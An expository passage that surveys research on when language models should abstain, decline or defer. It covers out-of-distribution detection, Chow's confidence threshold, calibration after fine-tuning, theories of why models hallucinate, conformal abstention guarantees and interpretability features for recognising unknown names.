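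Detection can fail even when familiar and foreign inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for any class of rules that has finite VC dimension, can treat any given input as foreign, and has no limit on how many inputs a rule may accept. For standard fully connected neural networks, they find that detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length meet that condition, but with one familiar class and finitely many inputs, the learner generally needs a class of rules that contains almost every possible rule. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar results for the seemingly easier task of ranking foreign inputs below familiar ones.

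Detection becomes possible under narrower assumptions. When there are only finitely many candidates for the familiar distribution, it requires one rule that is nearly the best both on familiar inputs and on every kind of foreign input that might turn up. This is plausible when familiar and foreign images differ clearly in both subject and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, "non-uniform" standard of learning, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the case. Still, Fang and colleagues seem right to advise against expecting one method to work everywhere, because what counts as foreign depends on inputs the learner hasn't seen.

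### Why density is a poor guide

Nalisnick and colleagues tested the density proposal on images. They used Glow, a generative model that can compute the density of any image. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. Density is usually reported in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher density.

| Training images | Unseen images of the same kind | Foreign images |
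|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases the unfamiliar images had the higher density. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of about 1.1 bits per dimension gives a typical house number roughly 2<sup>3,300</sup> times the density of a typical animal or vehicle. A detector that rejected low-density images would reject the photographs it had trained on before it rejected the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers didn't assign higher density to the animals and vehicles.

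Part of the explanation is that the densest point of a distribution may be nothing like its typical members. In a standard bell-curve distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies about 32 units away. Unfamiliar inputs that vary less than the training data can sit closer to the centre and so have a higher density. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the location and variance of the two sets of images explained much of the result.

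A better generative model wouldn't necessarily help. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density depends on how the data are expressed. If an invertible function *f* re-expresses each input, the new density is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

so the density falls wherever *f* spreads points apart and rises wherever it pushes them together. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot has trained on questions that mention a dose:

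| Dose | Share of questions | Average density per milligram | Density per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 mg | 30% | 3.3% | 30% |
| 10–100 mg | 20% | 0.22% | 20% |
| 100–1,000 mg | 50% | 0.056% | 50% |

If the detector uses milligrams, it treats the largest doses as the strangest, although half of the questions mention them. Using the logarithm of the dose, which contains the same information, makes the largest doses the most ordinary and the middle range the strangest. Le Lan and Dinh prove that re-expressing the data can make every point equally dense or completely reverse the ranking. They conclude that developers have to state which differences matter, because density alone doesn't determine this.

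This objection applies to detectors that use embeddings. A language model's own probability for a prompt doesn't change in this way, because text is made of discrete tokens. But that probability can also be misleading, since a prompt that repeats one word a hundred times is very predictable but unlike anything users ask.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that density is the wrong quantity for detecting foreign inputs. A detector should compare how probable an input is under the familiar and foreign sources, but *p*(*x*) covers only the familiar one. In their simplest example, familiar numbers average 0 and foreign ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of familiar numbers makes −3 look strange, even though the foreign source would hardly ever produce it. Ranking by that density correctly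 rates a random foreign number as stranger than a random familiar one 86% of the time. Treating larger numbers as stranger raises this to 92%, but choosing that rule requires knowing something about the foreign numbers.

Many detectors use the internal features of a trained classifier instead of a separate density model, but those features may not capture what makes an input unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and tested it on dogs. A standard measure of distance between features detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Training on more varied data helps, which is encouraging for large language models, but the improvement was slow on their hardest image tests.

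Adding a few unfamiliar examples to the training data helps only to a limited extent. In another test, the network learned to recognise keyboards, porcupines and an "anything else" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the "anything else" class, but not hamsters or mice. A model trained on a narrow set of examples of when to decline could fail in the same way.

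### Robots trained on successful demonstrations

Robot learning offers the cleanest practical test because the training data usually consist of successful demonstrations, and it is easy to check afterwards whether the robot completed its task, such as folding a towel. The detector is meant to stop the robot, or call a person, before a failure does any damage.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a detector called FAIL-Detect without using any failed runs. It works as follows:

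1. Train the robot's control policy to imitate successful demonstrations.
2. Train a score on the same demonstrations, so that it rises when the camera images and the robot's state look unfamiliar.
3. Run the policy, keep the runs that succeed, and record the score at each moment.
4. Use those recordings to set an alarm threshold for each moment of the task.

Their best score comes from a network *f* trained to turn observations from the demonstrations into random noise. For a new observation *O*, the network estimates the matching noise as *Z* = *O* + *f*(*O*, 0), and the score is the squared length of *Z*. Unfamiliar observations tend to give a longer vector than familiar ones, which should give ordinary-looking noise.

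The threshold at time *t* is

$$\eta_t = \mu_t + h\,s_t$$

where μ<sub>*t*</sub> is the average score in one group of successful runs and *s<sub>t</sub>* adjusts the width of the band over time. For each run in a second successful group, they find the largest scaled deviation from the average at any moment. The 95th percentile of those deviations is *h*. A new successful run should therefore set off the alarm at most 5% of the time, provided that it takes place under the same conditions.

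They tested this on four simulated tasks (placing a nut on a peg, moving a can into a bin, passing a hammer between two arms, and assembling a frame) and two physical ones (folding a towel and cleaning up a spill). Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robots. Random alarms would get 50%. If false alarms had stayed at the 5% target, 76% would mean the detector caught 57% of failures. Both averages use whichever score did best in each setting, which nobody could know without seeing some failures, so a detector in real use would probably do somewhat worse.

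The alarms often coincided with something going wrong, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper, so the score detects more than unfamiliar surroundings. But false alarms became very common when physical tasks started under unfamiliar conditions, for example with a crumpled towel, or a green one when the training towels had been white and grey. With thresholds set on ordinary runs, some scores flagged nearly every success. The robots often succeeded despite the change, and one policy cleaned up the spill with the green towel in 76% of 50 runs. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky enough to justify an alarm. Setting the threshold on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but the developer has to collect those runs first.

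A perfect detector of unfamiliarity would have much the same problem. In simulation, Xu and colleagues moved the camera up by 10 cm partway through some runs. The table below, calculated from their success rates for one type of policy, shows what would happen if the camera moved in half of all runs and the alarm went off in exactly those runs.

| Task | Success, normal camera | Success, moved camera | Failures caught | Successes interrupted |
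|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can into bin | 98% | 84% | 89% | 46% |
| Hammer between arms | 85% | 63% | 71% | 43% |
| Frame assembly | 77% | 53% | 67% | 41% |

Runs failed more often with the moved camera, so unfamiliarity is evidence that a run will fail. But most of the unfamiliar runs still succeeded, and some of the familiar ones failed.

Later work has tried to separate unfamiliarity from failure. *EqC* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning after deployment, labels runs only by whether they succeeded, because novelty detectors interrupt robots that are handling a new scene competently. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the scene looks unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions also vary a lot from sample to sample.

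*RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) requires only the relevant relationships between objects to look familiar. Based on the successful demonstrations, a vision-language model selects the relationships that matter at each stage, such as the one between the gripper and a cup. A separate detector monitors each relationship, and an unusual one triggers an alarm only if it matters at that stage. Across three physical tasks, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best rival. The improvement fits Le Lan and Dinh's conclusion, since the vision-language model supplies knowledge about which differences matter.

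The robot experiments also set their thresholds on the policy's own successes, which answer-only data written by other people don't provide. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, do the equivalent for language models. They sample 20 answers to each question and keep the question for calibration only if at least 18 are close enough to a reference answer. A new prompt gets a score, such as how much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning, and they calculate

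$$q = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of calibration prompts}}$$

If 4 of 99 calibration prompts score at least as high as the new one, *q* is 0.05, and a low enough *q* marks the prompt as likely to produce a hallucination. Calibration needs no wrong answers, but somebody has to check which questions the model gets right. The method also measures how the model behaves on a prompt, which is more relevant to abstention than how unusual the prompt looks.

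### Unfamiliar, unanswerable and harmful

The four prompts below show how familiarity can mislead a chatbot about both knowledge and harm.

| | Knowledge | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Looks unfamiliar but should get an answer | A new question the model can answer: "What is 48,317 + 20,965?" | An odd request that is harmless: "Write a wedding toast for two vending machines." |
| Looks familiar but should get a decline | A question with no answer: "In which year did Jane Austen win the Nobel Prize?" | A common request that is harmful: "Write an email from a bank asking customers for their passwords." |

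A chatbot that declined whatever looked unfamiliar would get all four wrong.

Failing to notice that an input is unfamiliar may not matter if the model can handle it. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a language model trained on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar examples, detectors based on the model's uncertainty also accepted more than 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI. This is a failure of OOD detection, but SNLI uses the same task, so the model may well have been able to answer many of those examples.

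An unfamiliar input is still a useful warning that a model may not know the answer. Models, like robots, probably make more mistakes on inputs far from their training data. A false alarm does little harm if the model responds by looking something up, asking what the user means or passing a question about medicines to the pharmacist. It does more harm if the model abstains outright, because the user loses an answer that may have been right.

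How familiar a request is can't justify refusing it as harmful. If the developer fits the detector to raw user traffic, common harmful requests will be familiar. If the developer removes the harmful requests first, the remaining prompts may still closely resemble them. A question about changing the lock on one's own door is very similar to one about picking a neighbour's lock, and a threshold loose enough to accept new harmless questions would probably accept the question about the neighbour's lock too. An elaborately disguised harmful request might look strange enough to set off the detector. That would be a good reason to examine the request more carefully, but the reason to refuse would have to come from what the user is asking for.

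## Abstaining by a confidence threshold

The probability that a model's answer is right is a better guide to whether it can answer a question than how unusual the question looks. If a developer can estimate that probability and say how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, simple algebra gives the confidence level below which the model does best to abstain, without anyone having to show it examples of abstaining.

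### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, answering scores on average

$$p - k(1-p) = (1+k)\,p - k$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of *k* = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 80%, an answer gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and at 70% it loses 0.2. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for 9.

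The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who analysed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. The same rule works with partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that taking 3 points off for an error creates the same incentives as giving 0.75 points for an abstention.

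The rule needs a value for *k*. No dataset of good answers contains one, so somebody has to choose it, and the right choice depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift.

The rule also needs calibrated confidence. If answers given 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time, a model that follows the rule with *k* = 3 loses 0.6 points on average for each one, while abstaining would score zero. In practice, developers use an estimate of *p*, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. Similarly, a chatbot that is overconfident about medicine but not about geography could use a higher threshold for medicine, but the developer would need examples of its medical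 mistakes to set that threshold.

Calibration also lets a developer predict the error rate without checking any answers. If a calibrated model answers ten questions with 90% confidence each, one answer should be wrong on average. Chow similarly argued in 1970 that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system rejects inputs at each threshold.

### The price of fewer errors

Selective prediction means answering some questions and abstaining on the rest. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) defines selective risk as the share of answers that are wrong, excluding abstentions. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both this risk and coverage, the share of questions answered. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

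Take a calibrated model and 100 questions, with 20 questions at each of five levels of confidence: 95%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%.

| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Score, *k* = 0 | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 5% | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| 80% | 40% | 12.5% | 35 | 30 | **20** |
| 60% | 60% | 22% | 47 | **34** | 8 |
| 40% | 80% | 31% | 55 | 30 | −20 |
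| 20% | 100% | 41% | **59** | 18 | −64 |

The best score in each column is in bold, and it occurs at the threshold given by Chow's rule. The model should answer every question when there is no penalty, and only the 40 questions with confidence above 75% when the penalty is 3.

The curve depends only on how well the model *ranks* questions. If it reported half its true confidence on every question, the curve would be unchanged, but the formula would pick the wrong point on it. A model that reports 59% on all 100 questions has the opposite problem. It is perfectly calibrated, because 59 of its answers are right, but it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. With a penalty of 3, it would have to abstain on every question.

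Kalai and colleagues report two points on such a curve for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the model answered 37% of the questions and got 57% of those wrong. When the prompt told it to guess if unsure, it answered 98.5% and got 78% of those wrong. The extra answers covered 61.7% of all questions but raised the share it got right by only 5.8 percentage points, so its guesses on the questions it had first declined were right roughly 9% of the time. The model was good at choosing which questions to decline, but it still answered too many for any sizeable penalty on wrong answers.

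### What correct answers teach about confidence

Positive-only data can, in principle, teach calibration. As the receptionist example showed, a model gets its lowest average loss when the probability it gives each answer matches how often that answer is correct. Overconfidence raises the loss even though the data contain no wrong answers. If a question has two plausible answers and the model's top answer is right 60% of the time, giving that answer a probability of 90% instead of 60% raises the average loss from 0.67 to 0.98. Training on correct answers therefore rewards the model for assigning accurate probabilities, but not for abstaining when it is unlikely to be right.

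Training calibrates the probability of a text, though, and Chow's rule needs the probability that the answer is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer in different words. If a model gives three such wordings probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%, it is 90% sure of the answer, but a 75% threshold on the probability of any single wording would make it abstain.

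A statement can also be common in the training data without being true. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier theory of hallucination by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as any statement that the source of the documents can produce. By that definition, a model that repeats a myth it was trained on isn't hallucinating. If 70% of the documents that mention a question repeat the myth, a model that matches those documents will be 70% confident in it.

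Grouping answers by meaning may reduce the problem of different wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) does this and adds up the probabilities in each group. It predicts that models trained by pretraining or SFT will be calibrated over these groups on data like their training data, if they can predict from the question alone how likely they are to give each answer. It also predicts that two things can break this calibration: reinforcement learning, because its objective is different, and writing out reasoning first, because the model may be unable to predict its answer before it reasons. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) cites evidence of strong calibration over meanings, but only for short answers that take a single step.

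Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem by giving models lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. Their pretrained models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and calibration improved with size. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and worked examples didn't fix this. It was apparently better at comparing listed answers than at recognising that none of them was right, and abstention is closer to the second task.

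### Calibration after fine-tuning

Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. These models looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. That temperature flattens a model's probabilities, so that a split of 99% to 1% becomes about 86% to 14%. The next year OpenAI reported that GPT-4 also became much less well calibrated after post-training, having been well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining.

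Recent measurements mostly agree that instruction tuning worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measures expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in six models before and after tuning. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the chat format added another 2.7 points of error. Part of the reason may be that models favour their own words. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

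Instruction-tuned models have often gone through reinforcement learning too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) comes closer by fine-tuning several models on the Tulu 3 SFT data and testing them on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Overconfidence appeared in these models and in publicly released tuned models, whichever dataset their developers had used. As a remedy, the paper tests label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the example token to all the others so that training doesn't push the model towards certainty. This reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy.

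SFT causes overconfidence even though it uses the same loss as pretraining. The loss rewards calibration on the training distribution, and exam questions come from a different distribution. A small dataset also lets a model fit its training examples almost perfectly, and once it gets them all right, it can lower its loss further by becoming more certain.

The size of the effect depends a lot on the details. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests 12 ways of computing confidence on six models and three datasets, and finds large differences before and after SFT. It measures a score's quality by the prediction rejection ratio, which runs from about 0 for random abstention to 1 for abstaining on the worst answers first. One more epoch could lower this ratio by as much as 0.29. The ratio reflects ranking more than calibration, so a drop may be worse for a developer using a threshold than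 poor calibration would be, because temperature can correct confidence that is uniformly too high but can't repair a bad ranking.

A developer who still has the pretrained model can use it to recalibrate the finished one. *BaseCal* (2026) finds that models are overconfident after both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and recalibrates them using signals from the pretrained model. The method needs no labelled answers, so it suits a developer who has only good examples, provided that the pretrained model was calibrated on the questions that matter.

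### Why a calibrated model still guesses

Calibration provides the confidence estimates used in Chow's rule, but a model that only samples from calibrated probabilities will guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such guessing causes errors even when the training data contain no errors.

They relate generating a response to judging whether a response is valid. Let *V* be the set of valid responses and *E* the set of plausible errors. In the judging test, half of the responses come from the training source and half are random members of *E*. Any language model can take this test by accepting a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/|*E*| and rejecting it otherwise. Then

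$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the probability that the model generates an error and err<sub>judge</sub> is the share of the test it gets wrong. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the responses it accepts and the total that the training source gives them. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, the model could lower its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

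The proof covers the two mistakes a judge can make:

- If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with probability above 1/|*E*|. The error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the judging error.
- If the model rejects valid responses that make up some share of the training source, then with a small δ it generates responses from its rejected group about that often. Few of these can be valid, because there are few valid responses and each rejected one has a low probability. The rest are errors.

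If a model has never seen a person's birthday, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, one right and 364 wrong. Each date gets 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It judges every wrong date correctly and the right one incorrectly, for an error rate of 50%. Here δ is zero, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model does generate a wrong date 99.7% of the time.

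A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training source always gives a date, δ rises to 1 for this model and the bound drops to zero. The model avoids errors only by departing from the data it was meant to imitate. Adding abstentions to the data doesn't remove the problem. If the source abstains on 30% of such questions and the model can't tell which, its best imitation is to abstain 30% of the time and invent a date the other 70%.

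For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate how many the model will get wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's result that the share of a sample seen only once estimates how much has not been seen at all. The exact bound subtracts some correction terms, the largest being about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and 1.5 for a hundred million. The estimate also misses some kinds of error. Books and articles usually get several mentions, yet models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles poorly.

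"Calibration" has two meanings here. In the theorem, it describes how often the model *generates* each response, while in Chow's rule it describes an *estimate* of how likely an answer is to be right, which the model can use to decide whether to answer. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance doesn't have to announce rain on 30% of mornings. Similarly, a model with calibrated estimates can withhold every answer with less than a 75% estimated chance of being right, and its output will then no longer match the training source. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also concludes that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain.

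### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute models' failure to abstain to the way researchers grade them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is Chow's rule with *k* = 0. The threshold is then zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale of 1 to 10 on which an abstention may get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6.

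Even a small penalty for errors can change which model ranks higher. When given no instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini ranks higher if each error loses more than about 0.08 points.

This matters for SFT, even though its loss involves no grading, because developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and decide when to stop training. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to say "I don't know" to unknown questions, it lost a few right answers but avoided many more wrong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject that model, but one who deducted more than 0.2 points for each wrong answer would choose it.

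Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. (Their 2025 preprint pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) In the 2026 paper, they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple method of reducing errors, having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. When the questions didn't mention scoring, this method lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points but raised the score calculated with a penalty of 1 by 7 to 23 points. When the questions did mention scoring, the method improved the score at every penalty, including zero, where it chose the better answer instead of abstaining.

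The same test shows that stating the penalty isn't enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 written into the question, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but their confidence was too high for the thresholds to work. A developer could also use such scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which a later section covers.

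### Good answers as an answer key

To fix overconfidence, a developer needs to know which of the model's answers are wrong, and can find out using a set of good answers. Suppose the developer has 10,000 factual questions with correct answers and trains the model on 8,000 of them. The developer can then test the model on the other 2,000 and compare its answers with the correct ones. If the model gets 700 wrong, those are 700 negative examples that no annotator had to write or mark. They are also this particular model's mistakes, which an annotator can't supply. The test questions must be held out of training, because a model that has memorised the answers will look more accurate than it is.

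Kadavath and colleagues used this method to train models to predict whether they could answer a question. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and compared them with the reference answer. If 20 were right, the training set got 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the model for this prediction and trained the model on these labels. The AUROC figures below measure how well it separated questions it could usually answer from the rest, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

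| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Word prediction | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Code | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The predictions were also very well calibrated on trivia. On the other tasks, the model trained only on trivia was often badly calibrated, mostly because it was underconfident. So an answer key for one subject gives some idea of what the model knows in another, but not a probability that a developer could safely use in Chow's formula.

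The answer key works best when each question has one short answer. Kadavath and colleagues graded answers by comparing strings, which can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong. They also give an example of the opposite problem, which they credit to Owain Evans. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about 75% of the time when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, so it will appear to know something. For long answers, a person or another model has to check each claim.

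Developers can use the resulting labels to set a threshold, to train a separate predictor or to write abstentions into a fine-tuning set, as a later section describes.

None of this works for harmful requests. An answer key identifies answers that are bad because they are wrong, but correct instructions for picking a neighbour's lock are worse than incorrect ones, so the model has more reason to refuse when it is more confident. An answer-only dataset has no entry for such a request, so there is nothing to compare the model's answer with. A good-only dataset may contain a refusal, and the model's answer would then differ from it, but only because somebody had already decided that the request called for a refusal. A developer could still use Chow's rule with *p* as the probability that a request is acceptable, but checking answers to acceptable questions gives no information about that probability.

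Questions with no answer, such as "In which year did Jane Austen win the Nobel Prize?", fall in between. This one won't appear in an answer key made of answered questions, but a model may be unsure of any year it gives. Wen and colleagues warn that answerability and human values are hard to capture as confidence in a response.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The answer key also offers a way around calibration. Instead of trusting the model's confidence, a developer can measure the error rate at each possible threshold and choose one that is low enough. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, turn this into a procedure:

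1. Choose the highest acceptable selective risk α, the acceptable chance δ that the procedure will fail (unrelated to the δ above), and a list of *K* thresholds.
2. Run the model on held-out questions, score its uncertainty on each, and mark its answers right or wrong against the reference answers.
3. For each threshold, count the *n* answers that pass it, and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate.
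4. Use the loosest threshold whose upper limit is at most α. If there is none, report that the target is out of reach.

In its simpler version, the upper limit is

$$\text{observed error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose α is 10%, δ is 5% and there are 20 thresholds. If 1,000 answers pass a threshold and 40 of them are wrong, the limit is 4% + 5.5% = 9.5%, which is below α, so the threshold is acceptable. If only 200 pass and 8 are wrong, the observed error rate is still 4%, but the limit is 16%, so the threshold fails.

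The chosen threshold keeps the true selective risk at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any uncertainty score, however badly calibrated, though a score that ranks answers poorly will make the model abstain more. The guarantee requires the developer to fix the list of thresholds before seeing the results and to divide δ by *K*. The proof includes both precautions, but the paper's printed algorithm omits them, so anyone who copies it loses the guarantee.

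Methods like this are often called conformal abstention, a term that Lee, Jung and Park credit to Yadkori and colleagues. Strict conformal prediction produces a *set* of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Dong and Shinnou distinguish their method from it because a chatbot has to give one answer or none.

The guarantee applies to the average over questions like the held-out ones. A chatbot could meet a 10% limit overall while being wrong on 30% of its answers about medicines, and the guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different questions after release. Lee, Jung and Park do not assume that questions keep coming from the same source. Their method adjusts the threshold after each question, using only a thumbs up or down from the user. If the model answers with 80% confidence and gets a thumbs down, every threshold below 80% would have led to the same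 mistake, so one response provides information about many thresholds. Over *T* questions, the number of errors above the permitted rate grows at most in proportion to √*T*, so the average excess shrinks towards zero. But a thumbs down is a negative example, so this method needs more than positive-only data.

### When someone else could answer

Deferral changes the comparison, because the alternative to answering is no longer worth a fixed zero points. Let *q* be the probability that the expert gets the question right, and let *c* be the cost of asking. With the same scoring as before, deferring earns (1 + *k*)*q* − *k* − *c* on average. This beats answering when

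$$q - p > \frac{c}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 3 points and a deduction of 0.2 points for the pharmacist's time, the chatbot should defer to the pharmacist if the pharmacist's chance of being right is more than 5 percentage points higher than its own. If both would score below zero, it should abstain.

| Question | Chatbot right | Pharmacist right | Score for answering | Score for deferring | Best choice |
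|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do you close today? | 99% | 99% | 0.96 | 0.76 | Answer |
| Can I take this antibiotic with my heart pills? | 90% | 99% | 0.60 | 0.76 | Defer |
| Is this rash an allergic reaction? | 50% | 90% | −1.00 | 0.40 | Defer |
| Which other pharmacy has this in stock? | 30% | 60% | −1.80 | −0.80 | Abstain |

The antibiotic question shows why a confidence threshold isn't enough to decide when to defer. The chatbot is 90% likely to be right, well above the 75% threshold, but the pharmacist is even more likely to be right.

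Training a model to follow this rule requires information about which questions the model gets wrong and which the expert gets wrong. A developer with an answer key and the pharmacist's unedited answers to the same questions can identify both, but curated data don't include the unedited answers. If the pharmacist wrote the good answers and an editor removed the mistakes, the pharmacist appears to be right every time. A chatbot that estimated *q* from these data would set it at 100% and, with these costs, defer every question on which it was less than 95% sure, including the one about stock that the pharmacist gets wrong 40% of the time.

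## What a pretrained model already knows about its own limits

A developer can check a model's answers to find out which questions it gets right. The model may also carry some of that information internally before any fine-tuning, in which case it would need to learn much less from a few good examples of declining.

Fine-tuning *teaches* a model when to decline if the model couldn't already tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If the model already represented the difference and the examples only connected it to declining, fine-tuning *elicits* the condition. A learner that starts from nothing has no basis for favouring the intended rule over an accidental one, such as the first section's "decline if the prompt mentions a neighbour, a pill or starlight". But if a model already has a strong internal signal for unfamiliar titles, training can lower the loss by linking that signal to "I don't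 know", so even one example might have a large effect.

If fine-tuning elicits a signal the model already has, researchers should be able to find that signal in the pretrained model. Changing the signal after fine-tuning should also change when the model declines.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the pretrained models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

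They then used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each feature, they subtracted the share of known names that activated it from the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 85 points. They ranked features by their worst score across the four kinds of name, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low.

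The best features were in the middle layers. One became active on altered names ("Michael Joordan", the film *20 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine"), and another became active on the real names.

The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained model, but the features also controlled the chat version, which Google had fine-tuned on data that included some refusals. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly all of them, and blocking that feature made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature instead made the model produce false claims about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

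This is good evidence for elicitation. Google's fine-tuning data included examples of declining to answer, but the pretrained model already distinguished names it could recall facts about from names it couldn't.

### A default that recognition switches off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. Without the chat format, the model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and said that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers' account of the difference runs as follows:

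1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. This seems to happen whatever the question is, so declining is the default.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which add to the push towards declining.
3. If the model recognises the name, "known answer" features suppress both groups. Asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball".
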